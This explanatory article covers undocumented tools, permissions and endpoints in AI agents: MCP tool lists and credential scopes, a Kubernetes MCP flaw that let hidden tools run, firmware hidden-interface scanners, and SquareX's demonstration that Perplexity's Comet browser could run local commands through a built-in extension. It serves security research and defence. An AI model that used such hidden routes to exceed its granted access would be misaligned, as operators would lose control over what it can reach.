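# Finding Undocumented Tools and Endpoints in Deployed AI Agents

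## How agents get tools, and what makes access undocumented

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as reading files, sending email or changing records in a database. Each function the agent can call is a tool. Whoever deploys an agent normally publishes some account of its abilities, such as a manual or a page of integrations, which users and security staff rely on when deciding what to trust the agent with. This account can be incomplete. A developer may leave a test function in the released version, or an administrator may issue the agent a key that grants far more access than its job needs. Undocumented access means a tool, a permission or an endpoint (an address at which a program accepts requests) that is reachable but absent from the documentation. Researchers who study routers and cameras also look for such endpoints, which they call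 hidden interfaces, though their papers define the term differently.

### From text to action

A language model by itself produces only text. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes the loop that turns a chatbot into an agent. In this loop, a program picks actions out of the model's output, tools carry them out, and the program feeds the results back into the model for the next round. The program that runs the loop, called the host, can be a commercial coding assistant or a script of a few dozen lines.

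*MCP Tools* (Beretta, Carlock and Pease), an article from the software company Elastic, follows one request through the loop. A user wants a summary of all security alerts for one machine. The host sends that prompt to the model along with the names, descriptions and parameters of the available tools. The model's output contains a request to call the alert tool with the machine's name filled in. Some hosts then ask the user to approve the call, while others proceed without asking. The alert tool runs and returns its raw data, and the host calls the model a second time to turn the data into an answer.

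When a model selects a tool, its only information about the tool is the text the host has supplied. Whether the action then succeeds depends on the tool's credential, a password, key or token that it presents to the system holding the data. A credential's scope is the set of operations it permits. If a ticket-reading tool's token also permits deleting accounts, the tool's code could use it to delete accounts, even if the description doesn't mention this.

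An agent can also have several tools that access the same data. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of ChatGPT and a user's Google Drive. ChatGPT can access the files through a dedicated Drive tool. It can also access them through two tools whose names don't mention Drive: a browser tool, if the user supplies a Google login, and a code-running tool, if it has the right access token.

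### An MCP session in order

Many hosts connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. According to the MCP documentation, the host creates one client, or connector, for each server, and that client handles traffic only with that server.

Up to the November 2025 version, a session had four steps. It opened with a handshake, in which the host sent its protocol version and capabilities and the server replied with its own (Padilla, 2026, *Exposed by Design*). The client then requested the list of tools. When the model's output contained a tool request, the client sent the server a call with the tool's name and arguments, and the server returned a result or an error.

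The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed the handshake but kept the list, call and result steps. Every request now includes the protocol version and the client's details, and a client that wants to know a server's capabilities in advance can send a separate discovery request (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The list is the closest thing MCP has to an inventory. According to the specification's page on tools, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each entry has a name, a description and an input schema. It may also have a display title, icons, an output schema and "annotations" about the tool's behaviour. Clients must treat the annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. No standard field gives the scope of the credential the tool uses.

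The tool list can also differ between clients. It covers the tools "currently available to the requesting client", and a server may vary it according to the authorisation sent with the request. Two reviewers with different tokens can therefore get different lists from the same server, and both lists will be correct. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog rules out differences between connections, which were previously possible. The list may still change over time, and a server that supports change notices should send them only to clients that have subscribed. Security researchers use the term "drift" for changes in what a server offers after someone has reviewed or approved it.

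### Local and remote servers

A local server runs on the user's machine. The host starts it as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output (stdio). Padilla notes that such a server runs under the user's identity, inherits the user's files and settings, and cannot be reached from other machines. According to MCP's documentation, quoted by Canale and Soulis, a local server "runs with your user account permissions". So a tool whose description mentions one folder may run in a process that can open every file the user can.

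A remote server is a web service, typically with many clients. Its exposure depends on who can connect to it, not on the user's file permissions. According to Padilla, popular hosting platforms give each new service a public address and don't enforce authentication (checking who is connecting) themselves. Unless the developer adds access controls, anyone on the internet can reach the server. By May 2026, the scanning company Censys could see more than 21,000 public MCP endpoints.

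### Authorisation, and tools left off the list

Authorisation checks what a given party may do. It is optional in the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), and the November 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) had the same wording. Servers that support authorisation and communicate over the web "should" follow the specification's scheme. Local stdio servers should not follow it, and should instead take their credentials from the environment, the settings a program inherits when it starts.

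If a remote server uses the scheme, it refuses any request without a token and directs the client to an authorisation service. Once the user approves, the service issues a token, which the client attaches to every later request. The server must check that the token was issued for it. Clients should request only the scopes they need. If a later call needs more, the server should refuse it and list the missing scopes, and the client can then request a new token that covers both the old scopes and the new ones. An agent's permissions can therefore grow as it works, and a review of its first token will not cover permissions added later. Servers also don't have to publish every scope they may require.

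That token controls the client's access to the server. A server that fetches tickets or documents from another system may hold a separate credential for that system, and the specification's scheme does not set that credential's scope. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that hosts MCP, advises that a server's token should reach only what its tools need, and that operators should enforce this scope at a point they control instead of relying on the agent to stay within it.

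Leaving a tool off the list does not by itself stop anyone from calling it. The tools page requires servers to "implement proper access controls" and provides an error for unknown tools, but it has no rule that servers must refuse calls to unlisted tools, so developers have to build that refusal.

The server mcp-server-kubernetes lets agents manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Its documentation described three settings as access controls, which an operator could use to limit an agent to read-only tools, non-destructive tools or a chosen set. GitLab's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that the server applied these settings when it listed tools but ignored them when it ran tools, so a client that had the name of a hidden tool could still call it. The advisory describes the access control as "effectively cosmetic."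 An operator who tested the settings by looking at the tool list would have concluded that they worked. OSV's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026), the entry in another such database, rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10. Version 3.6.0 fixed it.

Hiding tools can still be a sensible safeguard when combined with other limits. The Agentic AI Foundation cites GitHub's setup for agent workflows, in which a gateway restricts the tools an agent can see, the MCP server runs read-only, and a separate job with its own permissions handles all writes.

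### Documented, declared and reachable access

Because of these mechanics, an agent can have up to three different inventories of access. Documented access is what the manual lists. Declared access is what the system reports on request, which in MCP's case is the tool list. Reachable access is what the agent can actually do.

An agent's documented tools, declared tools and permitted operations can differ widely. Suppose a company runs a help-desk agent whose manual lists 5 tools: search tickets, open a ticket, reply, close a ticket and look up a help page. Its MCP server declares those 5 and also password reset, account merge and bulk export, for a total of 8. The server's credential for the ticketing system permits 30 operations, including deleting users and changing billing details. For simplicity, assume each tool performs exactly one of the 30.

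| Comparison | Numbers | Gap it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual and tool list | 5 and 8 | 3 declared tools missing from the manual | Tools that the server runs but does not list |
| Tool list and credential | 8 and 30 | 22 permitted operations that no declared tool performs | Whether the agent has any route to them |
| Manual and credential | 5 and 30 | 25 permitted operations missing from the manual | Which of them are already declared tools |

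Anyone can find the 3 extra tools by comparing the manual with the list. They may be harmless and mean only that nobody updated the manual. The 22 operations are harder to interpret. The credential allows at most 30 operations, but the agent also needs a route to each one, either an unlisted tool, as in the Kubernetes case, or a general tool that will forward any request to the ticketing system. If all 8 declared tools work, the agent can reach between 8 and 30 operations. The manual and the list can't narrow that range, so somebody has to read the server's code or test the running system.

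The gaps also need different fixes. Updating the manual documents the 3 tools, but the 22 operations remain available to the agent until an administrator issues a narrower credential.

### How much documentation agents come with

All of this assumes there is documentation to compare against. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched the public record as of 31 December 2025 for 45 pieces of information on each of 30 prominent agents, including release date, tools, sandboxing and outside testing. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields, about 17%.

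The missing information is concentrated in the fields a security reviewer would most want filled in. Of 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 were empty. Agents for business workflows lacked the most, with 66% of these fields missing, compared with 44% for chat-based agents. Nine of the 30 agents had no documented guardrails. Only four had a system card (a developer's report on a system's abilities and risks) for the agent as well as the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A report on the model alone need not cover the tools a particular product connects it to.

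Twenty of the agents supported MCP, so their users can add tools that the developer never described. Thirteen were business platforms on which customers build their own agents. A vendor's manual cannot list the tools of those agents, so it is up to the customers to document the agents, and the Index does not cover customers' records.

Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and correspondence, and tried demos where they could, but did not test how the agents behaved, so their figures cover only documented access. An empty field means that they found no public information, though the developer may still have thorough internal records. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, and 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments. The selection favours large, well-known products, so the figures provide little evidence about how well smaller ones are documented.

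### The shift towards tools that change things

The capabilities of undocumented tools matter as much as their number. Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers, created between November 2024 and February 2026, and used a language model to sort them into three kinds. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending a payment. Fourteen human validators labelled 100 tools each and agreed with the model's labels 81% of the time.

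Over those 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of usage, which Stein measured by downloads. Canale and Soulis, among others, repeat the figure as a share of usage. Stein had download counts for only 3,854 of the servers, which held 42,498 tools, and counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. Downloading a server with nine reading tools and one sending tool therefore counts as ten uses, even if no agent ever calls any of them. The counts also leave out remote servers that need no download, and Stein cautions that they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Of all published tools, without weighting by downloads, 36% were action tools.

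The direction of the change still seems reliable. The change was steeper among servers from registered companies, from 21% to 71% of downloads. The study cannot provide an estimate of undocumented tools, because Stein included only servers whose public descriptions clearly defined their tools, and did not follow individual servers as they changed.

In its data, the action tools that drove the rise were mostly general-purpose tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools of all kinds grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has a clear purpose, as Stein points out, while a browser tool can fetch a necessary file or malware. A manual can therefore list "browser" accurately and still give the reader little idea of what the agent can reach, because that depends on which sites the user is logged in to.

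## Hidden web interfaces in routers and cameras

Security researchers were looking for undocumented access in household devices years before AI agents came into wide use. Routers and cameras suit this work because their code may do more than the manual or the owner's screens show, and because researchers can buy a device, unpack its software and test it themselves. They can rarely do this with an agent that a company runs on its own servers.

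### Why devices answer requests their manuals never mention

Firmware is the software that a manufacturer installs on a device to run it. Owners still manage some devices through a special control program or a text console, but according to *Automated Dynamic Firmware Analysis at Scale* (2015), the web "quickly became the universal administration interface". Firmware therefore often includes a small web server. A router's owner opens the router's address in a browser, logs in and changes settings on pages that the router serves.

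Each click on those pages sends the router a request, and the router has to determine which code should handle it. *EAGLEYE* (Liu, Zheng et al., 2025) studied firmware from a range of devices and found much the same arrangement in most of them. The request contains a short name, called a routing token, for the function the user wants. The server looks up this name in a routing table and passes the request to the matching code, called the handler. Depending on the device, this "table" may be a long chain of conditions inside a compiled program or just the file names in a folder.

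The owner's menu is separate from this table. Suppose a developer removes the menu link to an old diagnostics page but leaves the handler and its name in place. The router will still run the handler for anyone who sends a request with the right name and, if the page requires one, a login. The lookup doesn't check whether the request came from a click on the menu. The manual is also separate, and somebody has to update it by hand.

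Liu and colleagues argue that hidden interfaces are also more likely to have flaws, because they get less testing and fewer updates than visible ones. They cite a 2023 memory error in a hidden interface in Citrix products, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, that could let an outsider run code on the device.

### What counts as hidden

Researchers don't agree on what "hidden" means. *Game of Hide-and-Seek* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which describes a search tool called IoTScope (IoT stands for "Internet of Things", everyday devices with a network connection), calls an interface hidden if it lets someone without a login change a device's settings or read sensitive information. This definition doesn't depend on documentation, so a page that appears in the manual still counts if it shows the administrator's password to someone without a login, while an undocumented page that requires a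 login does not.

IoTBolt, another firmware analysis tool, defines a hidden service as one that an ordinary user cannot see. EAGLEYE, by Liu and colleagues, looks for interfaces that are "accessible but not disclosed to users in the devices' documentation", whether or not they require a login. *PANGOLIN* (2026), by Jia, Yin and colleagues, which shares three authors with *EAGLEYE*, covers functions that a device's code supports but its web pages don't show.

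The table applies these four definitions to three imaginary pages.

| Imaginary page | IoTScope | IoTBolt | EAGLEYE | PANGOLIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the menu and the manual; shows the administrator's password without a login | Hidden | Not hidden | Not hidden | Not hidden |
| In neither the menu nor the manual; shows diagnostics after a login | Not hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| In the manual but missing from the menu; opens after a login | Not hidden | Hidden | Not hidden | Hidden |

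EAGLEYE's definition comes closest to undocumented access in agents, because it compares what the manual lists with what the device will do. Because the definitions differ, a reader has to check what each tool counted before comparing their totals. The vocabulary is still growing. *Unreachable Features?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, February 2026) describes the security risks of "invisible interfaces" in the same kind of device.

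### IoTScope: asking twice

IoTScope needs a copy of the firmware and either the device itself or an emulator, a program that imitates the device. The tool first searches the firmware for text that looks like the name of a web page or folder, and joins these names into candidate addresses. Most candidates are wrong because the tool often pairs folders with files that don't belong together. It produced an average of about 62,000 candidates per device across 17 devices.

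IoTScope then requests each candidate page twice, with and without a valid login. If the replies differ, the page exists and requires a login, so it is discarded. If they match, the page is either open to everyone or doesn't exist.

Separating open pages from missing ones is harder than it sounds. A web server should return a standard error code when a page is missing, but Xie and colleagues found devices that return a different code, and others that report success every time and mention the error only in the text. IoTScope therefore makes no attempt to interpret the replies and compares their characters. For two replies *a* and *b*, the similarity is

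2M / (La + Lb)

where La and Lb are the lengths of the replies and M is the length of the text they share. Identical replies score 1, and replies with nothing in common score 0.

Suppose one reply has 50 characters, another has 60, and they share 44. Their similarity is 88/110, or 0.8. A third reply has 140 characters and shares 19 with the 50-character reply, so their similarity is 38/190, or 0.2. With a threshold of 0.6, the tool groups the 50- and 60-character replies together and starts a new group for the 140-character one.

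After thousands of requests, some groups of responses are far larger than the rest. Since nearly all the guesses were wrong, IoTScope treats the large groups as error messages and keeps the small ones as open pages. Xie and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which gave averages of 4, 7 and 15 groups per device, and found the same results each time.

Some open pages, such as the login screen, are harmless. To find the risky ones, IoTScope checks whether a page's reply changes when the request includes settings taken from the device's own web pages, and whether the reply contains at least two words from a list of sensitive terms. An analyst then reads what remains.

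The tool reported 68 risky interfaces on the 17 devices, which came from 11 manufacturers. The analysts confirmed 44 as vulnerabilities, 43 of them previously unknown. They confirmed 34 of the 48 reports about information leaks and 10 of the 20 about settings. Reports about settings were less reliable because a changed reply sometimes meant only that the device had reported its status. Eleven of the devices had at least one vulnerability, and one D-Link router had 13. Xie and colleagues reported the new flaws to the manufacturers, and eight of the flaws received entries in the public CVE database.

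The one already known flaw that IoTScope found was a page on some Netgear routers that gave the administrator's password to anyone who requested it. The original public report covered 13 models, and IoTScope found the flaw on another. The page was a function inside the web server program rather than a file, so Firmadyne, an older tool that lists the files in the web folder, could not find it. Firmadyne also depends on emulation, which worked for only 6 of the 17 devices. On those six, Firmadyne found 9 vulnerabilities and IoTScope found 25.

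IoTScope discards everything behind a working login, and it can't find functions that respond only to a particular value elsewhere in the request, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. It recognises only two kinds of harm, changed settings and leaked information. Nobody had a complete list of the open functions on these devices, so the study gives no estimate of how many IoTScope missed.

### IoTBolt: subtracting one list from another

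IoTBolt identifies what the firmware's code can do, removes what a person can trigger through the user interface, and reports the rest.

The answer depends on both lists being complete. Suppose the code contains 40 functions and the user interface can trigger 34 of them, leaving 6 hidden. If the analysis fails to find 2 of the 34 in the interface, it will report 8 hidden functions, 2 of them false alarms. If it misses 5 of the 6 hidden functions in the code, it will report only 1, with no sign that the other 5 exist.

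The subtraction at least does not depend on logins, so a hidden service behind a password counts as much as an open one.

### EAGLEYE: learning from the requests people already make

EAGLEYE relies on a habit of firmware developers, who usually route a device's hidden functions in the same way as its public ones. If the names of the public functions appear in one part of the code or follow one style, the hidden names are probably nearby or look similar.

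A researcher first uses the device's documented features by hand while a recorder stores the requests. EAGLEYE compares the requests to find the part that names the function being called, filtering out parts that change for other reasons, such as timestamps. It then finds these known names in the firmware and gives the surrounding code to a language model (GPT-3.5 Turbo in the published tests). The model looks for the pattern the names share and lists other names that fit it.

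Liu and colleagues hold back some of the known names to check the model's output. If the model's list leaves them out, the system sends the errors back and prompts the model for a corrected list. One or two corrections gave the best accuracy on most devices, and further corrections made it much worse, possibly because the model was overfitting to a few odd cases. The final lists averaged 139 names per device.

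Finally, EAGLEYE sends requests to the device that are modelled on the recorded ones but use the new names. It uses the replies to help fill in any other inputs a function expects. If the device accepts a request and the manual doesn't mention the function, EAGLEYE reports a hidden interface.

Liu and colleagues tested 13 devices, mostly routers but also a camera, a video recorder and a storage device. They found 79 hidden interfaces across 12 of the devices; 27 were open without a login and 52 required one. They compared every finding with the manual by hand, used a second language model as a further check, and found no false alarms.

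One router, the Motorola CX2L, accounts for 34 of the 79 interfaces, including 28 of the 52 behind a login. Liu and colleagues conclude that hidden interfaces behind a login are about twice as common as open ones. Without the Motorola, 24 are behind a login and 21 are open, so their conclusion depends largely on one product.

The researchers also found 29 new vulnerabilities in the hidden interfaces and reported them all to the manufacturers. Seven received CVE entries. In the most serious case, anyone could use a hidden function to switch on a remote command line that is off by default, and take full control of the device. These vulnerabilities overlap with the 27 open interfaces because Liu and colleagues treat a missing login as a vulnerability in itself. On five of the devices, the two counts are identical.

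### How much better than IoTScope?

Liu and colleagues state that EAGLEYE found 25 times more hidden interfaces than IoTScope (79 versus 3). EAGLEYE clearly did better on these devices, but the ratio is a poor guide to how much better it would do on other devices.

The tools are hard to compare partly because they have different aims. IoTScope ignores everything behind a login, which rules out 52 of the 79 interfaces. To make the comparison fairer, Liu and colleagues ran IoTScope's candidate addresses through EAGLEYE's testing stage with a login. Two of IoTScope's three finds came from this hybrid. This was a reasonable approach, but it means that Liu and colleagues built and ran the version of IoTScope that their own tool, EAGLEYE, outperformed.

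IoTScope could not have found the Motorola router's 34 interfaces, because it guesses only addresses and that router's routing token is in the request's header, a block of extra information sent along with the address. Without that router, EAGLEYE found 45 interfaces and IoTScope at most 3, a ratio of at least 15. The ratio is also unstable because IoTScope found so few interfaces. If it had found one more, the original ratio would have dropped from 26 to about 20.

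The fairest comparison is on interfaces open without a login, which IoTScope was designed to find. EAGLEYE found 27 of these and IoTScope found 1, so EAGLEYE's advantage does not come only from the extra category. But IoTScope averaged 2.6 confirmed vulnerabilities per device in its developers' own tests, compared with one open interface across 13 devices in this comparison. The two studies used different devices and counted different things, and either difference could explain much of the gap between IoTScope's results.

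The comparison also leaves out any interfaces that both tools missed. Counting those would require a complete list of interfaces for at least one device, which the researchers did not have. Liu and colleagues say that EAGLEYE may miss interfaces whose names don't follow the common pattern, and that they aimed to reveal some hidden interfaces rather than all of them.

### Half of the interfaces missed

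In *PANGOLIN*, Jia and colleagues tested 12 devices whose web software mixes several kinds of code, such as compiled programs and Lua or Python scripts. Their system, also called PANGOLIN, traces how a request passes between these programs and uses a language model to work out what inputs each function expects. It found 1,793 functions that the devices' web pages did not show, compared with 875 found by EAGLEYE on the same devices.

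On six devices, EAGLEYE found as many hidden functions as PANGOLIN. On the other six, it found none of the 918 that PANGOLIN found, including 289 on one router. According to Jia and colleagues, those six devices choose a handler by combining several parts of the request, often across different files and programming languages, and EAGLEYE's simple substitutions could not reproduce the combinations. EAGLEYE seems to find all of a device's hidden functions or none, depending on whether it can work out the routing.

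By this count EAGLEYE missed 51% of the hidden functions, and the true share may be higher, since PANGOLIN presumably misses some too. But the percentage depends heavily on the choice of devices. Three routers from one manufacturer, GL-iNet, account for 842 of the 918, and their similar totals (281, 272 and 289) suggest that they share much of their software. A safer conclusion is that EAGLEYE failed on the products of four manufacturers.

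PANGOLIN also found far more hidden functions than the earlier studies, about 149 per device compared with 6 in EAGLEYE's original test. The gap is not a reliable measure of how newer devices differ from older ones, because Jia and colleagues looked for functions missing from the web pages, without using the manual to decide what was hidden, and deliberately chose products with complicated software. PANGOLIN produced inputs without obvious errors for only 2,253 (79%) of the 2,856 functions it found, including public ones.

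Logins make an even larger difference here than in the 2025 study. Of the 1,793 hidden functions, 1,776 were behind a login, so a tool that searches only for interfaces that need no login, as IoTScope does, could have found at most 17 of them, under 1%. Functions behind a login are less dangerous because an attacker needs an account first, but in one EAGLEYE case, any logged-in user could run commands on the device with the highest privileges.

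A tool may also find a function but be unable to test it. On the six devices where both tools found the same functions, EAGLEYE led to 4 vulnerabilities and PANGOLIN to 14. Jia and colleagues explain that EAGLEYE needs informative error messages to determine what inputs a function requires, and some devices don't provide them. Across all functions, PANGOLIN found 68 new vulnerabilities, 45 of them in hidden functions, and the manufacturers confirmed all 68.

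### Why the manual leaves things out

Liu and colleagues give four reasons why interfaces go undocumented.

The most familiar cause of hidden interfaces is leftover code. Developers create an interface to debug or monitor a device during development, and nobody removes it before release. On one device, the researchers found records from the developers' version-control system, which tracks changes to code. This suggests that the manufacturer had not properly separated its development and production systems.

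Faulty permission checks can also expose functions not meant for customers, and the researchers give the remote command line described above as an example. Such faults explain why outsiders can reach an interface better than they explain why the manual omits it, since a manufacturer would be unlikely to document an internal function it believed outsiders couldn't reach.

The other two reasons explain deliberate omissions. A manufacturer may leave out a function to make misuse less likely, or because it is meant for someone else. One device had an undocumented remote-management interface that internet providers, not owners, use to configure and monitor it. A manufacturer may also omit advanced settings because most people should leave them at their defaults. On one device, the internal name of such a settings page included the word "hidden".

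These explanations are plausible, but Liu and colleagues inferred them from the firmware and illustrate them with only a handful of devices. They don't report how many of the 79 interfaces each explanation covers. Their breakdown by function suggests that leftover debugging tools don't account for all of them. Only 3 interfaces provide debug information, compared with 21 for system information, 17 for configuration information and 12 for network settings. The breakdown isn't conclusive, though, because an old development tool could fall into any of these categories.

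The right fix for an undocumented interface depends on why it was left out of the documentation. A manufacturer can delete leftover code without anyone noticing, but deleting the remote-management interface would stop internet providers from supporting their customers. For that interface, the manufacturer has to choose between documenting it, restricting who can use it, and accepting the risk.

### What European device rules require

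*CYBER; Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024) is the current edition of EN 303 645, a standard from the European standards organisation ETSI. It covers consumer devices such as smart cameras, baby monitors and the gateways that connect other devices, but not industrial equipment. It aims to provide baseline protection against elementary attacks, not against a determined expert.

Its companion specification, ETSI's *TS 103 645* (2024), requires manufacturers to disable all unused interfaces that someone could reach over a network. The explanatory text mentions interfaces needed only during development, which matches the leftover code that Liu and colleagues describe. The specification also requires authentication for security-related changes to a device's configuration, with an exception for some basic network protocols.

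A separate provision covers debug interfaces. An earlier wording, which the testing company Kiwa (2024) quotes, required manufacturers to disable in software any "physically accessible" debug interface, such as a set of contacts on the circuit board. The 2024 specification drops that condition, so it covers all debug interfaces, but it lets manufacturers protect an interface with strong authentication or access control instead of disabling it.

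Other provisions are recommendations, which use "should" instead of "shall". Manufacturers should enable only the software services a device needs and keep its code to the minimum necessary. In an example under the second recommendation, unused code is removed and "not considered to be benign".

If manufacturers followed all of this, many of the open interfaces in the firmware studies would disappear, but devices could still have undocumented ones. The rule on unused interfaces doesn't apply to one that somebody uses, such as the remote-management interface for internet providers. ETSI also accepts access control as a way of disabling an interface, so a forgotten function behind a good login could comply. The provisions on reducing exposure don't require manufacturers to tell owners which interfaces a device has. ETSI does require accessible documentation of external sensors, so an owner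 should be able to learn that a product contains a microphone, but not necessarily that it has a second administration page.

### Claims to test against agents

The firmware studies suggest six claims that could also be true of agents. If so, each would affect how to read the cases that follow.

1. Removing a function from view does not switch it off. The Kubernetes server that hid tools from its list but still ran them is one agent example. More would show that the mistake is common and not peculiar to one developer.

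2. Most undocumented access is behind a login. If so, scans of the internet will find only a small part of it in agents, because they see what a stranger can reach. Employees, customers and the agents themselves already have accounts.

3. Search methods fail on whole products at a time. An agent scanner that reports nothing may then have failed to understand how that agent's tools work, and a clean result would be weak evidence that the agent has no undocumented access.

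4. Finding undocumented access takes both the code and the running system. IoTScope and EAGLEYE got their candidates from firmware and confirmed them on devices. Agent scanners that only read tool descriptions should therefore miss tools that are absent from the list, as well as permissions that show up only when somebody uses them.

5. Some omissions are intentional. Operators who receive a report should then respond in different ways, with some removing the function and others defending it as a feature meant for staff or partners.

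6. Many automated findings do not survive a human check. About a third of IoTScope's reports turned out to be harmless, on devices that the researchers owned and could test freely. The share could well be higher for agents, where outsiders often cannot try the function they have found.

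## Functions found inside released products: Comet and Claude Code

Some agents run partly on the user's own computer, so researchers can inspect that part of their code. Comet, Perplexity's web browser, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, both had functions that their manuals barely mentioned or left out. The security company SquareX found that Comet had an interface for running programs on the user's computer, and showed that it worked. People who read Claude Code's source found dozens of features controlled by on/off switches in the code, but customers probably had no way to use most of them.

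### What browsers normally forbid

Browsers run code from almost every web page they open. To limit the damage a malicious page can do, they run this code in a sandbox, where it cannot start other programs or browse the computer's files. Extensions, the add-ons that change how a browser works, have more privileges than web pages, but they can't start arbitrary programs either.

Extensions have one approved way to reach a local program, called native messaging. Mozilla's *WebExtensions/Native Messaging* gives password managers as a typical example. A program on the computer stores and encrypts the passwords, and a small extension fills them in on web pages.

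Google's *Native messaging* sets out the conditions under which a Chrome extension can contact a local program. The program must register itself by saving a file that gives its location and lists each allowed extension individually, without wildcards. The extension must declare that it uses native messaging. An extension can therefore contact only a program that is already installed and whose file lists that extension.

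A SquareX researcher told SiliconANGLE (*SquareX warns hidden API in Perplexity's Comet browser enables full device takeover*, 2025) that traditional browsers require both this registration and the user's consent. Google's page describes the registration and the declared permission, but does not mention a prompt each time an extension contacts the program. Most of the protection comes from preventing the extension from choosing which program to run.

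### The interface in Comet

Perplexity built Comet on Chromium, the open-source base of Google Chrome, and added an agent that clicks, types and opens pages for the user. Staufer and colleagues gave it the highest autonomy rating in their index because it doesn't ask for approval once a user has started it.

According to SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands*, Comet came with two built-in extensions. One carried out the agent's actions, and the other processed browser data and monitored the first. Neither appeared in the extensions panel, and users could not turn them off. The extension that carried out actions could also run any command on the computer through an interface.

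This interface was part of Comet's support for MCP, which helps explain its power. A host starts a local MCP server as a subprocess, so any function that adds local servers must be able to launch a program. If the function accepts any command as the "server", it can launch any program. SquareX told SiliconANGLE that Perplexity's limited documentation covered only the feature's purpose, not that the built-in extensions had permanent access to the interface or could launch programs without the user's permission.

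Ordinary websites could not use the interface. Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity's Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* reports that both extensions communicated only with Perplexity's own web addresses. SquareX was concerned that anyone who took over a page at one of those addresses, or one of the extensions, would gain control of the user's computer. SquareX found no evidence that Perplexity had misused the interface.

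For the demonstration, the researchers switched on developer mode, a setting for people who build extensions, and manually installed an extension that impersonated one of the built-in ones. They then ran known ransomware on the test machine. SquareX said a flaw in Perplexity's website or an attack on the user's network connection would require less from the user. It did not demonstrate either, and told Help Net Security that it had chosen impersonation to avoid compromising Perplexity. The demonstration is therefore good evidence of what the interface could do, but provides little evidence of how easily a remote attacker could have reached it.

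### The dispute over consent

A Perplexity spokesperson called the report "entirely false" in a statement to TechRadar, published in *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*, and objected that a person, not Comet's assistant, had turned on developer mode and installed malware. The spokesperson also denied that Comet lacked user consent, saying that users set up local MCP servers themselves, specify the command to run, and must confirm any further command from the server. In the company's view, the "hidden API" was simply how Comet runs local servers.

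SquareX replied that it had never claimed the assistant installed the extension. It said it had shown what permissions the interface had, and that impersonation was only one way to reach them. It also said that its researchers had not set up a local server and, according to SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*, that they never saw a request for permission. SquareX said the attack had worked on every Comet browser on Windows and macOS without extra configuration.

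Both descriptions could be accurate. Comet might have asked for consent on the settings page where users add a server, while the underlying function ran any command it received from a built-in extension. Consent would then have been required only on that page, much as the Kubernetes server's access settings applied only to its tool list. Press coverage quotes no explanation from Perplexity for why the demonstration produced no prompt.

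It's also unclear how many users had such a settings page. In September 2025 TestingCatalog, a site that reports on unreleased software features, found support for local MCP servers in development versions of Comet and said it was not yet live. TestingCatalog's *Perplexity tests Messages integration and usage credits* (2026) still described it as unreleased the following February. If that is right, the interface SquareX reached in November was for a feature that most users could not yet turn on. But the two articles disagree about remote MCP servers, which the first treats as already supported and the second calls unreleased.

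SquareX says it contacted Perplexity about the bug on 4 November 2025 and had received no response when it published on 19 November. Perplexity says it could not open the document SquareX linked to, and that SquareX never answered its request for access.

The demonstration stopped working soon after publication. Hackread's *Hidden 'AI Key' in Perplexity's Comet Browser Allows Full Device Control* reports that it had worked the day before but now produced a message that local MCP was not enabled. Perplexity confirmed to Help Net Security that it had disabled the interface out of an "abundance of caution", arguing that the publicity would encourage people to try their own attacks. This shows that the interface was active in the released browser and that Perplexity could turn it off for everyone, though disabling it as a precaution is not an admission of fault.

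There is less independent evidence on the other points. SquareX says three outside researchers reproduced the attack, but the press reports don't name them. The AI Agent Index entry for Comet lists the hidden interface among reported problems and reports that no third-party testing of the product was found. Lionel Litty of the security company Menlo Security, quoted in SecurityBuzz's *Hidden API Sparks Fears Over AI Browser Security*, partly agreed with each side. He thought the demonstrated attack had to clear "a significant bar" and that built-in extensions are common in Chromium browsers. But he also thought nobody should be able to replace such an extension from the browser's extension settings, even in developer mode.

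On this evidence, SquareX is probably right that commands could run without a prompt, and Perplexity is right that the attack in the video needed a lot of help from the user. It is still unclear whether anyone could have reached the interface without that help.

### When only the vendor's pages have access

Perplexity called SquareX's scenario contrived and told Help Net Security that SquareX knew nothing about Perplexity's internal safeguards. It said that phishing an employee would matter only if that person had access to Comet's production systems, and that every technology company faces this risk. This should reassure users only to the extent that a company protects all the web pages its browser trusts.

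An earlier case in the Opera browser shows how this can go wrong. The Hacker News' *Opera MyFlaw Flaw* (2024) describes a built-in extension for sending files between a phone and a computer. The extension could open files outside the browser's sandbox, and only pages on Opera's own domains could contact it. Guardio Labs researchers found that one of those domains still hosted an old version of the feature's web page, which lacked the current version's protections. An attacker could have used that page to run files on the user's computer.

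Guardio reported the flaw on 17 November 2023, and Opera fixed it within five days. The attack also required a malicious extension and a click from the user. Still, the Opera case makes SquareX's warning about Perplexity's pages more plausible, but it doesn't show that Perplexity had a similarly neglected page, and SquareX did not report finding one.

### Functions reserved for the vendor in super apps

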